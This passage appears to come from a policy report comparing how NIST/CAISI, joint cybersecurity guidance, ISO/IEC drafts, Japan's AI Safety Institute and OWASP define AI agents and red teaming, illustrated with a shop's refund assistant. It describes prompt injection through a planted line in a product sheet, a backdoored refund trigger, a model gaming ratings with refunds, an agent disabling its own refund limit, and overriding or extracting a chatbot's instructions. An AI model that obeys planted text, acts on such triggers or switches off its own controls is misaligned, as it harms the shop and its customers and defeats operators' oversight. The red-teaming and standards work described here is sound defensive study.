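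An agent system may also contain "multiple sub-agents" and software that co-ordinates them. Configuration D can therefore be a single agent system, like C, so a vendor that tested either could truthfully say it had red-teamed "an AI agent system". CAISI evidently knows that the two differ, because it asks separately which threats are unique to multi-agent systems.

CAISI treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as synonyms. This is probably closer to how vendors use the terms, but it loses the distinction the OECD's working paper draws between them.

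### What the request leaves out

CAISI asked only about agents that can "affect external state", which it explains as persistent changes outside the agent system. A refund qualifies because the money stays in the customer's account after the conversation ends. An assistant that can only search the catalogue and look up orders falls outside the request, and so does one that only writes notes to its own memory.

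This test depends on where the system ends, which the request doesn't define. A changed delivery address is an internal change if the shop counts its order database as part of the assistant, and an external one otherwise. The test is also not a good boundary for a red team, because an assistant that can only read may still leak data. For instance, it could send a customer's address to an attacker's server in a web request, which may or may not count as a persistent change.

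The request also excludes chatbots and retrieval systems "that are not orchestrated to act autonomously", which rules out configuration B. Under this wording, a product that the shop calls a chatbot is in scope once it can issue refunds. A human approval step probably doesn't exclude it, because the request says that agent systems *can* run with little or no human oversight, not that they must, and it lists approvals among the ways of controlling an agent.

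Another exclusion concerns the threat model. CAISI did not want comments on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks, so in this request the agent is mainly the target. It can also cause harm without an attacker. The request covers three sources of risk:

- Hostile data, such as the order planted in a product sheet or poisoned training data.
- A deliberate backdoor, such as a model that someone has trained to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase.
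- An uncompromised model that pursues the wrong objective. An assistant rewarded for customer ratings might hand out refunds to raise its score.

CAISI set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. This is reasonable for a consultation on new risks, but a red team that used the list as its threat model could miss a payment interface that accepts instructions from anyone. Sinha and colleagues' comparison of published papers suggests that AI red teams already tend to neglect conventional software.

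### Controls on the model, the system and the people

CAISI's questions about defences sort controls into three groups and separate the model from the rest of the agent more clearly than NIST's red-teaming definitions do.

| Group | Examples in the request | A version for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Making the model more robust to prompt injection | Train the model to ignore orders hidden in product sheets |
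| Agent system-level | Prompt engineering, limits on data or tools, continuous monitoring | Let the refund tool pay only for orders that the customer placed |
| Human oversight | Approval of consequential actions, management of untrusted data, network access permissions | Have staff approve refunds above a set amount |

The grouping helps testers interpret a result. Suppose a red team plants its line in the product sheet and no money goes out. If the model ignored the line, it is robust, at least against that attack. If an employee noticed the odd refund and rejected it, both the model and the tool limits failed, and a busier employee might have approved it. Testers can find out which happened by repeating the attack with one control switched off at a time.

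Prompt engineering counts as a system-level control, so testing a model together with the shop's written instructions is more than a model test. Classifying network permissions under human oversight is odder, because a person sets them but software enforces them.

CAISI also asked how well controls keep working when the model, the scaffolding or the tools change, or when the agent joins a multi-agent system. It asked what documentation from model developers would help the companies that build agents, and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. Those questions address the gap in the EU's rules, under which a model provider can keep its red-team findings from the shop. But CAISI was only gathering answers to inform voluntary guidelines.

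### The AI Agent Standards Initiative and what followed

NIST expanded this work into a larger programme on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols for communication between agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) page adds that the agency will analyse gaps in existing standards and use the results to write voluntary guidelines. NIST also plans security evaluations that would let consumers compare products. Both pages describe agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions", which is much looser than the description in CAISI's request.

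The early consultations concerned adoption and identity more than testing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, CAISI planned April listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, while another NIST centre sought comments on how software agents should prove their identity and permissions. NIST returned to identity in two blog posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Identity matters to a red team because the payment service has to know whether a refund request comes from the shop's agent.

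In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a more formal definition of an agent in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US critical infrastructure. The definition repeats CAISI's wording about a generative model, scaffolding and discretionary actions almost exactly, but uses the term "SI agents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". GovCIO Media reports that the White House recently required agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official documents. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

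The new label doesn't seem to mean a more powerful kind of machine, since the document treats "highly capable" SI agents as a subset. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), published in SecurityWeek, kept the old term, "AI agents". Anyone comparing US and foreign definitions now has to treat the two labels as equivalent.

Some changes do affect the meaning. Under the new wording, agent systems "typically" have a generative model and scaffolding, so the definition could cover other designs. It also includes the phrases "receive information" and "in service of a specified goal" in its description of what agents do. Mentioning input improves on most of the definitions the OECD compared.

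The October document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A refund triggered by the planted line is therefore not a control incident, but the assistant disabling its own refund limit to finish a task sooner would be one. Testers who only imitate attackers would probably miss the second problem. The practices apply to incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which the EU's powers are in dispute, but they are voluntary.

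CAISSI has since turned to another kind of evaluation. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft. Uplift usually means the extra ability that people gain from using AI, so an uplift study measures that gain rather than whether an attacker can hijack an agent.

### The joint guidance of April 2026

US cybersecurity agencies had already connected agents with red teaming. NSA (2026) announced the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote it with the NSA, CISA and the corresponding agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NIST is not among the authors.

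The guidance defines agentic AI systems as "composed of one or more agents" that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. This makes an agent part of an agentic system, whereas CAISI uses the two terms interchangeably. One agent is enough, so configuration C counts as agentic AI, although it would not under the OECD paper's general usage. The model does not have to be generative, but the guidance concentrates on large language models. It also lists the attributes of an agent, including its inputs, goals, tools and permissions. This list would give a red team a good inventory of what to attack.

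The NSA separates agentic from generative AI by saying that traditional generative AI "typically requires human validation" while agentic systems are designed to operate autonomously. This contrast doesn't always hold, because a customer may act on configuration B's false promise without anyone validating it, and configuration C may wait for someone to approve every refund. In the same guidance, the NSA tells organisations to require human approval for high-impact actions, so it can't mean that approval stops a system from being agentic.

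ASD's ACSC and the other agencies recommend exercises, including "multi-agent red teaming", to find loopholes and unintended behaviour before release, and regular red-team exercises aimed at agentic behaviour once the system is running. They also advise evaluators to vary the agent's autonomy, its tools and whether other agents are present. They don't define red teaming, and they concede that current evaluation methods can miss critical security problems.

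One of their scenarios closely resembles the shop. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and connects it to another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing what the component may access. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up, and poor separation between agents lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds. Red-teaming the model would reveal none of this. Testing the support agent alone might expose the stale permissions, but testers would find the route to the refunds only if they could attack the connected agents together.

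The guidance also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, with a human added when the stakes are high. Anthropic's shop trial gives reason to doubt approval by agents alone, at least when the agents share a model. The agencies more cautiously advise using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which may already rule out an assistant that can pay out money on its own.

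## ISO/IEC: the terminology standard and the draft on red teaming

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop international standards for information technology. Standards bodies from many countries agree on the wording by comment and vote, so no single government can revoke a definition. The US definition of red teaming, by contrast, began in an executive order that the next president revoked. ISO and IEC have published a vocabulary for AI and a specification for testing AI, and they are preparing a specification on red teaming. The vocabulary has included a definition of an AI agent since 2022, but that definition is broad enough to include a thermostat.

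### Who agrees to a definition

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and each has the right to join any committee whose subject interests it. The AI committee, SC 42, dates from 2017 and has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute, according to ISO. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended the committee's April 2026 meeting, with the United States and China among the countries represented. An older committee, SC 7, covers software testing, so the two share a working group on testing AI.

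A project starts as a proposal, which the national bodies vote on. A working group then writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote again before publication. ISO numbers these stages from 10 (proposal) to 60 (publication). Consensus does not require unanimity, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) recorded a British objection among the resolutions of its October 2024 meeting in Versailles. At the same meeting, the committee sent a proposed standard on describing machine-learning models to a twelve-week ballot.

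A definition in a standard is a single phrase, ideally one that could replace the term in a sentence. Definitions cross-reference words that have their own entries, so a change to one entry can alter the meaning of several others. Some entries come from older standards. The AI vocabulary's definition of "automated" is adapted from ISO/IEC 2382, a general computing vocabulary. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), has decided to revise ISO/IEC 2382 in 22 parts.

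### System, model and autonomy

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that produces outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, to serve "human-defined objectives". The shop's configurations B, C and D all meet this definition.

The wording resembles the OECD's but leaves out inference. Read literally, it covers even the web form that rejects every return after 30 days, since the form produces decisions for an objective the shop has set. It also doesn't require AI techniques, since a note states only that an AI system *can* use them to develop a model. Some of this breadth is deliberate, because ISO/IEC also counts expert systems as AI systems, and these apply knowledge collected from human specialists.

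The entry for "model" is broader still. It covers any "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system, a process, data or almost anything else, which would include a cardboard model of the shop. ISO/IEC took most of this wording from a 2006 standard. A narrower entry defines a "machine learning model" as a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from input. This is much closer to what a red team means by a model, although the entry's example, the straight line y = 3 + 7x, is too simple to need red teaming.

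"Autonomy" is the entry most likely to mislead. An autonomous system can change its own goal or its "intended domain of use" without outside intervention or supervision. The refund assistant isn't autonomous in this sense, even if it issues refunds immediately and unsupervised. ISO/IEC would call it "automated", because it works without human intervention under specified conditions. The EU AI Act refers to systems with varying levels of *autonomy*, while the corresponding ISO/IEC note uses *automation*. If a contract takes its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, a vendor that promises an "autonomous agent" has promised an assistant that can change its own goal from handling refunds to something else.

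### An agent from before the chatbots

ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. AI textbooks have used "agent" in roughly this sense since the 1990s, for robots, game-playing programs and very simple devices such as a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches on the heating to reach a target. The standard was published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released, and its definition of an agent does not mention language models, tools or scaffolding.

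ISO/IEC 22989 defines agents much more broadly than CAISI, the US centre for AI standards. A robot vacuum cleaner and the shop's refund assistant are both agents under ISO/IEC 22989, but only the refund assistant has the generative model and scaffolding that CAISI requires. Someone who claims to have "red-teamed the AI agent" in the ISO/IEC sense may therefore have tested a product that contains no language model.

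Other bodies find the breadth useful. FAME's *Artificial intelligence agent (AI agent)* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, adopts the definition almost word for word. oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, applies it to agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. But oneM2M also notes that these agents have no inherent access to sensor readings, so they fit poorly with a definition that begins with sensing.

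The definition fits the refund assistant only if reading counts as sensing. If it does, the definition helps a red team by drawing attention to what the agent takes in, which most of the definitions in the OECD's comparison don't do. A tester who lists everything the assistant "senses" will include the supplier's product sheet, where an attacker might plant an instruction.

The definition is harder to apply when a person must approve every refund. The assistant reads messages and prepares requests without help, but no money moves until someone approves the request. Whether the whole arrangement is still "automated" depends on which conditions someone specifies, and the definition leaves that open.

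ISO/IEC may be revising the entry, but nothing public confirms it. SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025) on 26 October 2025, but the project's public listing doesn't state its subject. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has received a proposal for a separate glossary of terms for AI agents in future networks. ITU's *Proposal to start a new work item on Y.TD-AIAN* (2026) lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and China Telecom among the sponsors. ITU's stated reason for the glossary is the lack of unified terminology. If the glossary differs from ISO/IEC 22989, there will be one more definition to reconcile.

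### What the generative AI amendment adds

A first amendment is much further along. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), went to the national bodies for a twelve-week vote that closed on 17 November 2025. It covers generative AI, and several of its new terms fit the shop well. For example, it defines a "retrieval-augmented generation system" as a generative AI system that also retrieves existing data to inform what it produces, which describes configuration B well.

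The draft also defines an "AI model" as a "model used in an AI system". This definition makes every AI model part of a system, so a model that no system uses yet would not be an AI model, although the EU regulates general-purpose models at that stage.

SC 42 and SC 7 used different wording in their testing specification, published the month the vote closed. It defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge", and a note extends this to the rules in an expert system. The shop's stored returns policy might also qualify, since it holds knowledge that software can read. A tester following this definition could treat the policy documents as part of the model, while most engineers would place them in the system around it.

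The definition of "prompt" is also awkward. The draft defines it as an input that gives "overarching instructions on how to process the input", which fits the shop's own instructions better than a customer's question. Yet the clause on retrieval mentions a "user prompt". That clause notes that retrieval helps to reduce hallucinations (fluent but false output), but does not mention that retrieved documents can contain an attack.

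None of the new definitions covers agents or tools, so configuration C still depends on the 2022 entry. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed three years for the amendment and set a target publication date of 26 October 2026. The European version is planned for March 2027.

### Where model testing comes in the sequence

The testing specification is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2. Most of its method comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series on testing software of any kind. That series describes test processes for the whole organisation, for managing a project's tests, and for running them. Anyone who claims to follow TS 42119-2 must use those processes and document the results as the series requires.

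Risk determines which tests to run. The shop would list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each problem is, and choose tests for the worst ones. TS 42119-2 suggests looking for risks in areas such as the data, the model, the inputs and the outputs, "which connect to a wider system". A planted line in a product sheet is an input risk, and a refund to the wrong person is an output risk. When the shop adds the refund tool, a bad output becomes more severe even though the model is the same, so a fresh risk assessment should lead to new tests. This improves on guidance that asks for retesting only when a developer retrains the model.

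The specification then arranges testing in a sequence of "test levels". Four come from ordinary software testing, and SC 42 and SC 7 added two for AI between unit testing and integration testing.

| Test level | What the shop might test |
|---|---|
| Unit testing | The code that fills in a refund request |
| Data quality testing (new for AI) | The data used to train or adjust the model |
| Model testing (new for AI) | Whether the model alone answers questions about returns correctly and without bias |
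| Integration testing | Whether the refund tool receives the amount that the model requested |
| System testing | The complete assistant, with its filter, documents and tool |
| Acceptance testing | Whether staff and customers find the assistant acceptable |

Model testing thus comes early, and several later stages can reveal problems it missed. If the assistant uses more than one model, each gets its own data and model tests. The specification calls it "essential" to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the product is running. This would help the shop notice if its supplier changed the model without warning. Data quality testing is less practical because the shop is unlikely to have access to the data behind a model it rents.

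The sequence doesn't include red teaming. ISO/IEC uses "test type" for testing that focuses on one quality, such as security, and notes that a test type can run at several levels. Red teaming seems to be a test type, because testers can attack the model alone or the complete assistant. NIST's AI 700-2 instead classifies red teaming as a "testing level", so a team that combines the two vocabularies in one plan could end up treating red teaming as a single stage to complete before moving on.

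### The draft on red teaming

SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), or TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025. According to its scope, the document will give "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI system. It will cover terminology, risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, and ways to report the findings. It will follow the processes of the 29119 series "as appropriate".

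The project is still listed at stage 20.00, when a committee adds new work to its programme. The formal study of a working draft comes later, according to the ISO stage list on the page for ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2* (2025). A German listing of the red-teaming project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also shows it as an approved work item, assigned to the joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7. ISO/IEC has therefore not settled its definition of red teaming, and no vendor can yet conform to TS 42119-7.

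South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) proposed the project and serves as its editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The article's examples of red teaming findings include a generative system that gives incorrect information and one whose protections someone bypasses. An honest customer could encounter the first, so ETRI evidently favours a broad meaning of red teaming over one limited to imitating attackers.

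ETRI's researchers also present types of red team, and criteria for using them, across the whole development cycle. According to its scope, the draft will also give recommendations for building red teaming into an AI system's life cycle, which under ISO/IEC 22989 runs from inception to retirement. Red teaming would then involve much more than typing prompts into a finished model. At the shop, a red team could question the plan to let a model issue refunds before anyone writes code, attack the assistant before launch, and return when the shop adds a tool for cancelling orders. Questioning the refund plan is close to the kind of challenge that Majumdar and colleagues want to restore. The case for the approach is sensible, but ETRI has an interest in its own proposal, and its support isn't evidence that life-cycle red teaming finds more flaws.

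The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, another project in the series, is narrower. Singapore has championed the proposal, which covers text-to-text generative systems. It limits red teaming to "prompt-based attacks" on the grounds that governments and companies mostly work this way. It excludes data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs information about the training data from a model's outputs. Part 8 would bring the prompt-only usage that CSET had noticed into an international document.

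The narrower scope could leave gaps in a case like the refund assistant. A payment is not text, so configuration C may fall outside Part 8 altogether. It's also unclear whether a line hidden in a product sheet counts as a prompt-based attack, because nobody types it into the chat. Part 8 is meant to build on Part 7, so the joint working group at least has a chance to make the two consistent.

### Agreement takes time

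The best argument for this route is that others reuse the results. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the European edition of the vocabulary, reproduces the international text unchanged. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by December 2023. A company in Portugal and its supplier in Norway can therefore cite the same definitions in a contract. Regulators can cite them too. On the cover of the final draft of TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC reminded reviewers that national regulations may come to refer to such documents. The EU AI Act, however, keeps its own legal definition of an AI system.

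Fixed wording is valuable in a contract that runs for years. US agencies recently replaced "AI agents" with "SI agents" in official documents, and a contract that cites a dated ISO/IEC standard is unaffected by such changes. But fixed wording also means that a definition of an agent written before ChatGPT stayed in force while agents became common products.

The ISO/IEC process is slow. ETRI says TS 42119-2 took more than five years of effort. SC 42 registered the red-teaming project in April 2025, and the public listings show no later stage. Some of the delay comes from getting the United States and China to accept the same text, but a tester who needs a method this year will have to look elsewhere.

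ISO/IEC lists the vocabulary as free but charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page TS 42119-2, and following it requires at least two more standards from the 29119 series. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small company that receives a report claiming conformity may not pay to find out what the claim means.

It is more doubtful that one guide can serve every kind of AI. General guidance can tell any tester to state objectives, choose attack vectors and record findings, but it is less likely to explain how to plant an instruction in a product sheet and trace the refund that follows. The proposal for Part 8 supports this doubt. Its justification is that the existing general documents on AI testing, including TS 42119-2, give no specific guidance on text-generating systems. The same reasoning would support a separate part on agents that use tools.

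## Japan's AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is free, and testers can use it while ISO/IEC finishes its own red-teaming document. The guide sets out fifteen steps, from deciding to launch a red team to checking that the fixes worked. Its definition of red teaming covers the people who would respond to an attack as well as the software, and its procedure starts with the model alone and ends with the whole system. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as a government body with about 30 staff that studies how to evaluate AI. The institute also takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

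### Testing the response as well as the software

The institute defines red teaming as a way to check "the effectiveness of response structure and countermeasures for AI Safety" against the methods attackers use on AI systems. Countermeasures are safeguards such as filters. The guide doesn't define "response structure", but the term presumably means the people and procedures that detect and handle attacks, since the guide advises red teams to record whether the system's operator detected each successful attack.

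In the shop example, a limit on refunds is a countermeasure. The response structure would include the employee who notices twenty refunds to one address and the manager who can switch off the refund tool. A red team that obtained the refunds but never asked whether anyone noticed would have tested the countermeasure but not the response structure, and the definition covers both.

The definition fits a deployed system better than a model. A bare model can have countermeasures, because its developer may have trained it to refuse certain requests, but it has no response structure to check if nobody operates it as a service. Configuration A is a borderline case because the company that hosts the model may watch for abuse and block accounts, but the shop has no part in that response.

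Some of the institute's practical advice makes the response harder to test. The institute advises red teams to notify the affected departments in advance and, if necessary, to ask them to suppress alerts or exclude the test from monitoring. This is sensible because a large test can flood the logs, but an exercise with alerts switched off reveals little about whether staff would notice a real attack. To test both halves of the definition, a red team would have to run some attacks with monitoring on and without warning the staff who monitor the system.

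The definitions of system and model come from the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business, and Japan AI Safety Institute has used them since the guide's first version in September 2024. An AI system works at various levels of autonomy and "incorporates a software element that has a learning function". An AI model is "incorporated into an AI system", is obtained through machine learning, and produces predictions from input.

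The OECD definition relies on inference, but the Japanese one relies on learning, so it excludes the web form that rejects late returns and the expert systems that ISO/IEC counts as AI. The Japanese definition probably covers software produced through machine learning, whether or not the software goes on learning. Taken literally, it might exclude many chatbots, because a language model usually stops learning when its training ends. The institute can't mean that, since it treats learning from users after release as an optional feature with its own risks.

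### What counts as an "LLM system"

The guide defines AI systems in general, but it covers only "LLM systems", meaning AI systems with a large language model (LLM) as a component. The shop's configurations B, C and D are LLM systems, while the model in A is only a component.

The institute says that companies often use a model that another company runs, and that even if the model is secure and well tested, the system built on it may not be. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about parts and wholes, but the institute bases an instruction on it, which is to red-team "the AI system as a whole".

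"LLM system" still describes many possible targets, so the guide asks the team to make several choices.

| Choice | Options in the guide | What the shop might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The company's own model, another organisation's model with further training, an open-source model, or a model reached through an external interface | It rents a model through an interface |
| Usage pattern | What happens to the model's output, which sources the model reads, and how the model itself learns | Output can trigger refunds; the model reads product sheets; it doesn't learn from customers |
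| Target environment | Live system, staging copy or development version | A staging copy with a dummy payment service |
| Access point | The internet, an office or development site, or a data centre | The chat window, and the folder that receives suppliers' product sheets |

The configuration largely determines how much the testers can see. In black-box testing they know nothing about the internal workings, while in white-box testing they know the design and other details. A commercial model generally allows only black-box testing, and its terms of use may limit the number of queries. But the shop's testers could examine the code of the shop's own filter and refund tool, so one exercise can combine both approaches.

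The usage pattern affects what an attack can achieve. If only a person reads the output, the main dangers are harmful text and leaked information. If other software acts on the output, an attacker who controls the model's words may also control that software. The institute's examples are database queries and operating-system commands, but the same risk applies to a refund request. The institute also tells testers to look for plug-ins with excessive privileges, which at the shop could mean a refund tool that can pay any bank account.

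Attacking the live system shows how the real safeguards behave, but it may disrupt the service. If the system learns from its conversations, the attacks may also degrade it. Testing a staging copy avoids both risks, though the institute warns that the results may differ from those on the live system. For example, the shop's dummy payment service might accept a request that the real one would reject.

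The access point suggests who the attacker is. Someone attacking over the internet is usually an outsider, whereas someone attacking from inside the office may be an employee, a contractor or an intruder who has got past the firewall. The team can choose a different environment and access point for each scenario.

The team also decides how much proof it needs to count an attack as successful. It can show that the attack might work, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. Two companies could therefore both follow the guide and mean different things by a "successful attack". The institute partly solves this by asking for a report that lists the preconditions, the routes of attack and why each attack was counted as a success.

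### From individual prompts to the whole system

Before attacking, the team writes risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong and how much damage it would do. It then turns them into attack scenarios by following the attack through the system. The team considers whether a malicious input can get past the first filter or into a document that the model will read, whether the model will then produce harmful output, and whether that output will get past the final checks and do damage.

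The attack itself has three stages, compared with four phases in the guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit. In the first stage, the team tests individual prompts by sending the model many ready-made attacks, without tailoring them to the system, to learn which techniques work. One technique asks the model to play a role, and another disguises a forbidden word in code. An annex to the institute's guide labels this a test of the "LLM core". Automated tools run most of the tests, but they report many false successes, so experts have to check the promising ones by hand.

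In the second stage, the testers prepare attacks on the particular system. They start with an output that would cause harm and work backwards to an input that might produce it. Suppose the shop's payment service pays whenever it receives a valid order number and an amount. The testers need the model to send such a request, so they write a line for the product sheet using a technique that worked in the first stage. The attack can include steps other than typing prompts, such as placing the altered sheet among the shop's documents.

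In the third stage, testers run these procedures against the whole system and adjust them as they see the results. In the shop example, they have to check both whether the model writes a refund request and whether the payment service would pay it. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. The institute therefore advises teams to repeat attacks, and to set the number of attempts and a clear criterion for success.

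Starting with individual prompts saves work because many attack scenarios need the same first move, such as getting the model to ignore its instructions. But the institute warns that automated attack tools, used alone, assess only the risk from prompts. Its list of tools includes Garak, the NVIDIA tool that CSET surveyed, so a company that has run only Garak has completed roughly the first stage. The institute's free evaluation software, released in September 2025, helps companies apply its guides, but by the same reasoning it can't replace an attack on the whole system.

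### What the exercise on a retrieval chatbot found

To illustrate the procedure, the Japan AI Safety Institute red-teamed a chatbot that retrieved documents from an internal database to help a company's staff with security work. The testers wrote 7 risk scenarios and 21 attack scenarios, and tried about 10,000 attack inputs on the model alone. They then prepared 70 attack procedures and ran 61 of them, along with 12 revised ones and 27 new ones. The final report on the exercise is in the Japanese edition of the guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025).

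Seven attacks succeeded or may have succeeded, and the testers traced them to three weaknesses.

| Weakness | Attacks | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Users could override the chatbot's instructions | 3 | Medium |
| The system did not filter out confidential documents | 3 | Medium |
| The chatbot might reveal its hidden instructions | 1 | Low |

Access to confidential documents is the best example of a flaw that testers cannot find in the first stage. The database held a document that ordinary users weren't supposed to see, but the system handled it like any other, and the testers reached it with requests in ordinary language. Prompting the model alone could not have revealed this, because the model by itself has no access to the company's documents. A more robust model might not have helped much, since the chatbot is meant to summarise documents on request. The proposed remedies were to scan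 uploads for confidentiality labels and to restrict access to each document accordingly, neither of which changes the model.

The guide has a similar example, in which a system leaks confidential information about a member of the organisation. Testers first check whether the database holds more information about members than necessary, which they can do without prompting the chatbot.

Testing the whole system also showed that some of the model's weaknesses mattered less because of how the chatbot was used. The testers got harmful text past the output filter by having the model encode it. The Japan AI Safety Institute still judged serious harm unlikely, because only staff used the chatbot, they reviewed its answers before clients saw them, and no other software acted on the output. The report warns that new functions could change this. For instance, if an administrator fed the answers into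 an automated script, a malicious command could delete data.

For the shop, the equivalent change is moving from configuration B to C. The guide's examples of when to retest include changes to the model's parameters, its written instructions and the security measures around it. The examples don't include new tools, but the list is not exhaustive.

The exercise is weaker evidence of how common such flaws are, because the testers had put the confidential document and a contaminated one into the database themselves so that the attacks could succeed. They also skipped the scenario in which employees read documents beyond their access rights. According to the worksheet in the annex, they considered this scenario unlikely because the environment did not manage access rights.

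The risk ratings also depend heavily on judgement. In the worksheet, the team rated the mistaken upload of a restricted document as a high risk. The final report rated it medium after the attacks had succeeded, and concluded that nothing needed urgent action. Yet on the report's own scale, a direct leak of confidential information is high impact.

The testers also didn't check whether the chatbot's answers were true, because they were taking an attacker's viewpoint. The guide says that risk scenarios should cover misinformation and users who come across harmful information by accident. A plan should therefore include the honest customer who is given the wrong returns deadline, though an exercise like this one could still miss that case.

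### Agents as testers, but not yet as targets

In August 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute still listed version 1.10 of the guide, from March 2025, as the newest, and promised further revisions. The guide doesn't define an AI agent. It discusses agents as tools for the red team, which can give an agent an objective and a strategy and have it write attack prompts. In its March 2026 status report, the institute lists agents among the new developments it needs to consider.

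Much of the guide suits configuration C. Testers can treat the refund tool as a plug-in, check its privileges and follow an attack through to the payment. But the guide's attack scenarios follow a single pass from input to output, whereas an agent reads the result of each action before acting again. A planted line that doesn't trigger a refund immediately might make the assistant look up a customer's order, then use the result to request the refund. Testers would need to follow the attack through every action and result.

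The guide is less helpful for configuration D. It tells testers to distinguish the models in a system by function and to trace the information passed between them. This would at least show that the approving agent relies on messages from the refund agent, but none of the guide's worked examples has one agent trying to mislead another.

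## OWASP's red-teaming guide

OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security, and volunteers write much of its guidance. Its GenAI Security Project began with a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models, and later took on red teaming and agents. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into four phases: model, implementation, system and runtime. This separates the bare model from the software around it more clearly than NIST's definitions of red teaming do. But the phases don't match the shop's four configurations, and tests of the refund tool appear in three of the phases.

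### How volunteers wrote it

OWASP's working draft, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative* (2024), called generative AI red teaming "still a black art". Its revision history lists three versions between 7 and 14 June 2024, as members responded to one another's comments. OWASP published the finished guide seven months later, whereas ISO/IEC took more than five years to produce its specification on testing AI. The OWASP guide credits 27 contributors and four reviewers.

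OWASP describes the guide as an introductory primer. It lists techniques instead of giving full methods and lets readers pick the items that suit them, so a vendor that tried three items from the checklists could truthfully say it had used the guide.

Companies help pay for the work, and OWASP states that sponsors get recognition but no special say in the project. The supporters, which contribute resources and expertise, include the firms Giskard and Prompt Security, and the guide's list of testing tools includes a product from each. This isn't evidence of bias, because the list is alphabetical and OWASP tells readers to judge the tools for themselves. Still, readers may want to know about the overlap when a vendor cites OWASP in its own favour.

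OWASP is linked to formal standards mainly through a separate project, the *AI Exchange*, which claims to have shaped ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act.

### The four phases

OWASP's guide gives two definitions of red teaming. Its opening pages describe red teaming as simulating adversarial behaviour to find weaknesses in security, safety and trust. A longer definition doesn't mention an adversary and adds "performance gaps" to the list of things to find. In the guide, red teaming covers the model and every layer of the application around it.

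| Phase | What the testers attack | A possible finding at the shop | Deliverables OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model in isolation, and the process that produced it | Role play gets the model to insult a customer | Five reports |
| Implementation | Written instructions, filters, retrieved documents | A fake product review puts a phishing link into the assistant's answer | None |
| System | The other components, and their links with the model | The payment service accepts a refund request from anyone | None |
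| Runtime | People and agents at work | Staff approve a bad refund because the assistant is usually right | Results for each of twelve agent tasks |

In the model phase, testers try to provoke toxic or biased output, get past the refusals the model learned in training, extract training data, and copy the model's weights. They also examine the model's history, such as whether someone hid malware in the model file or tampered with the training data. The shop rents its model, so its testers could try many of the attacks but examine little of the history. OWASP expects testers to deliver a vulnerability report on how the model was developed, a robustness assessment, an evaluation of the built-in defences, a risk assessment, and an analysis of ethics and bias.

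Even this phase extends beyond configuration A. The checklist includes trying to recover the "system prompt" (the instructions that the shop writes for the assistant), which a bare model doesn't have.

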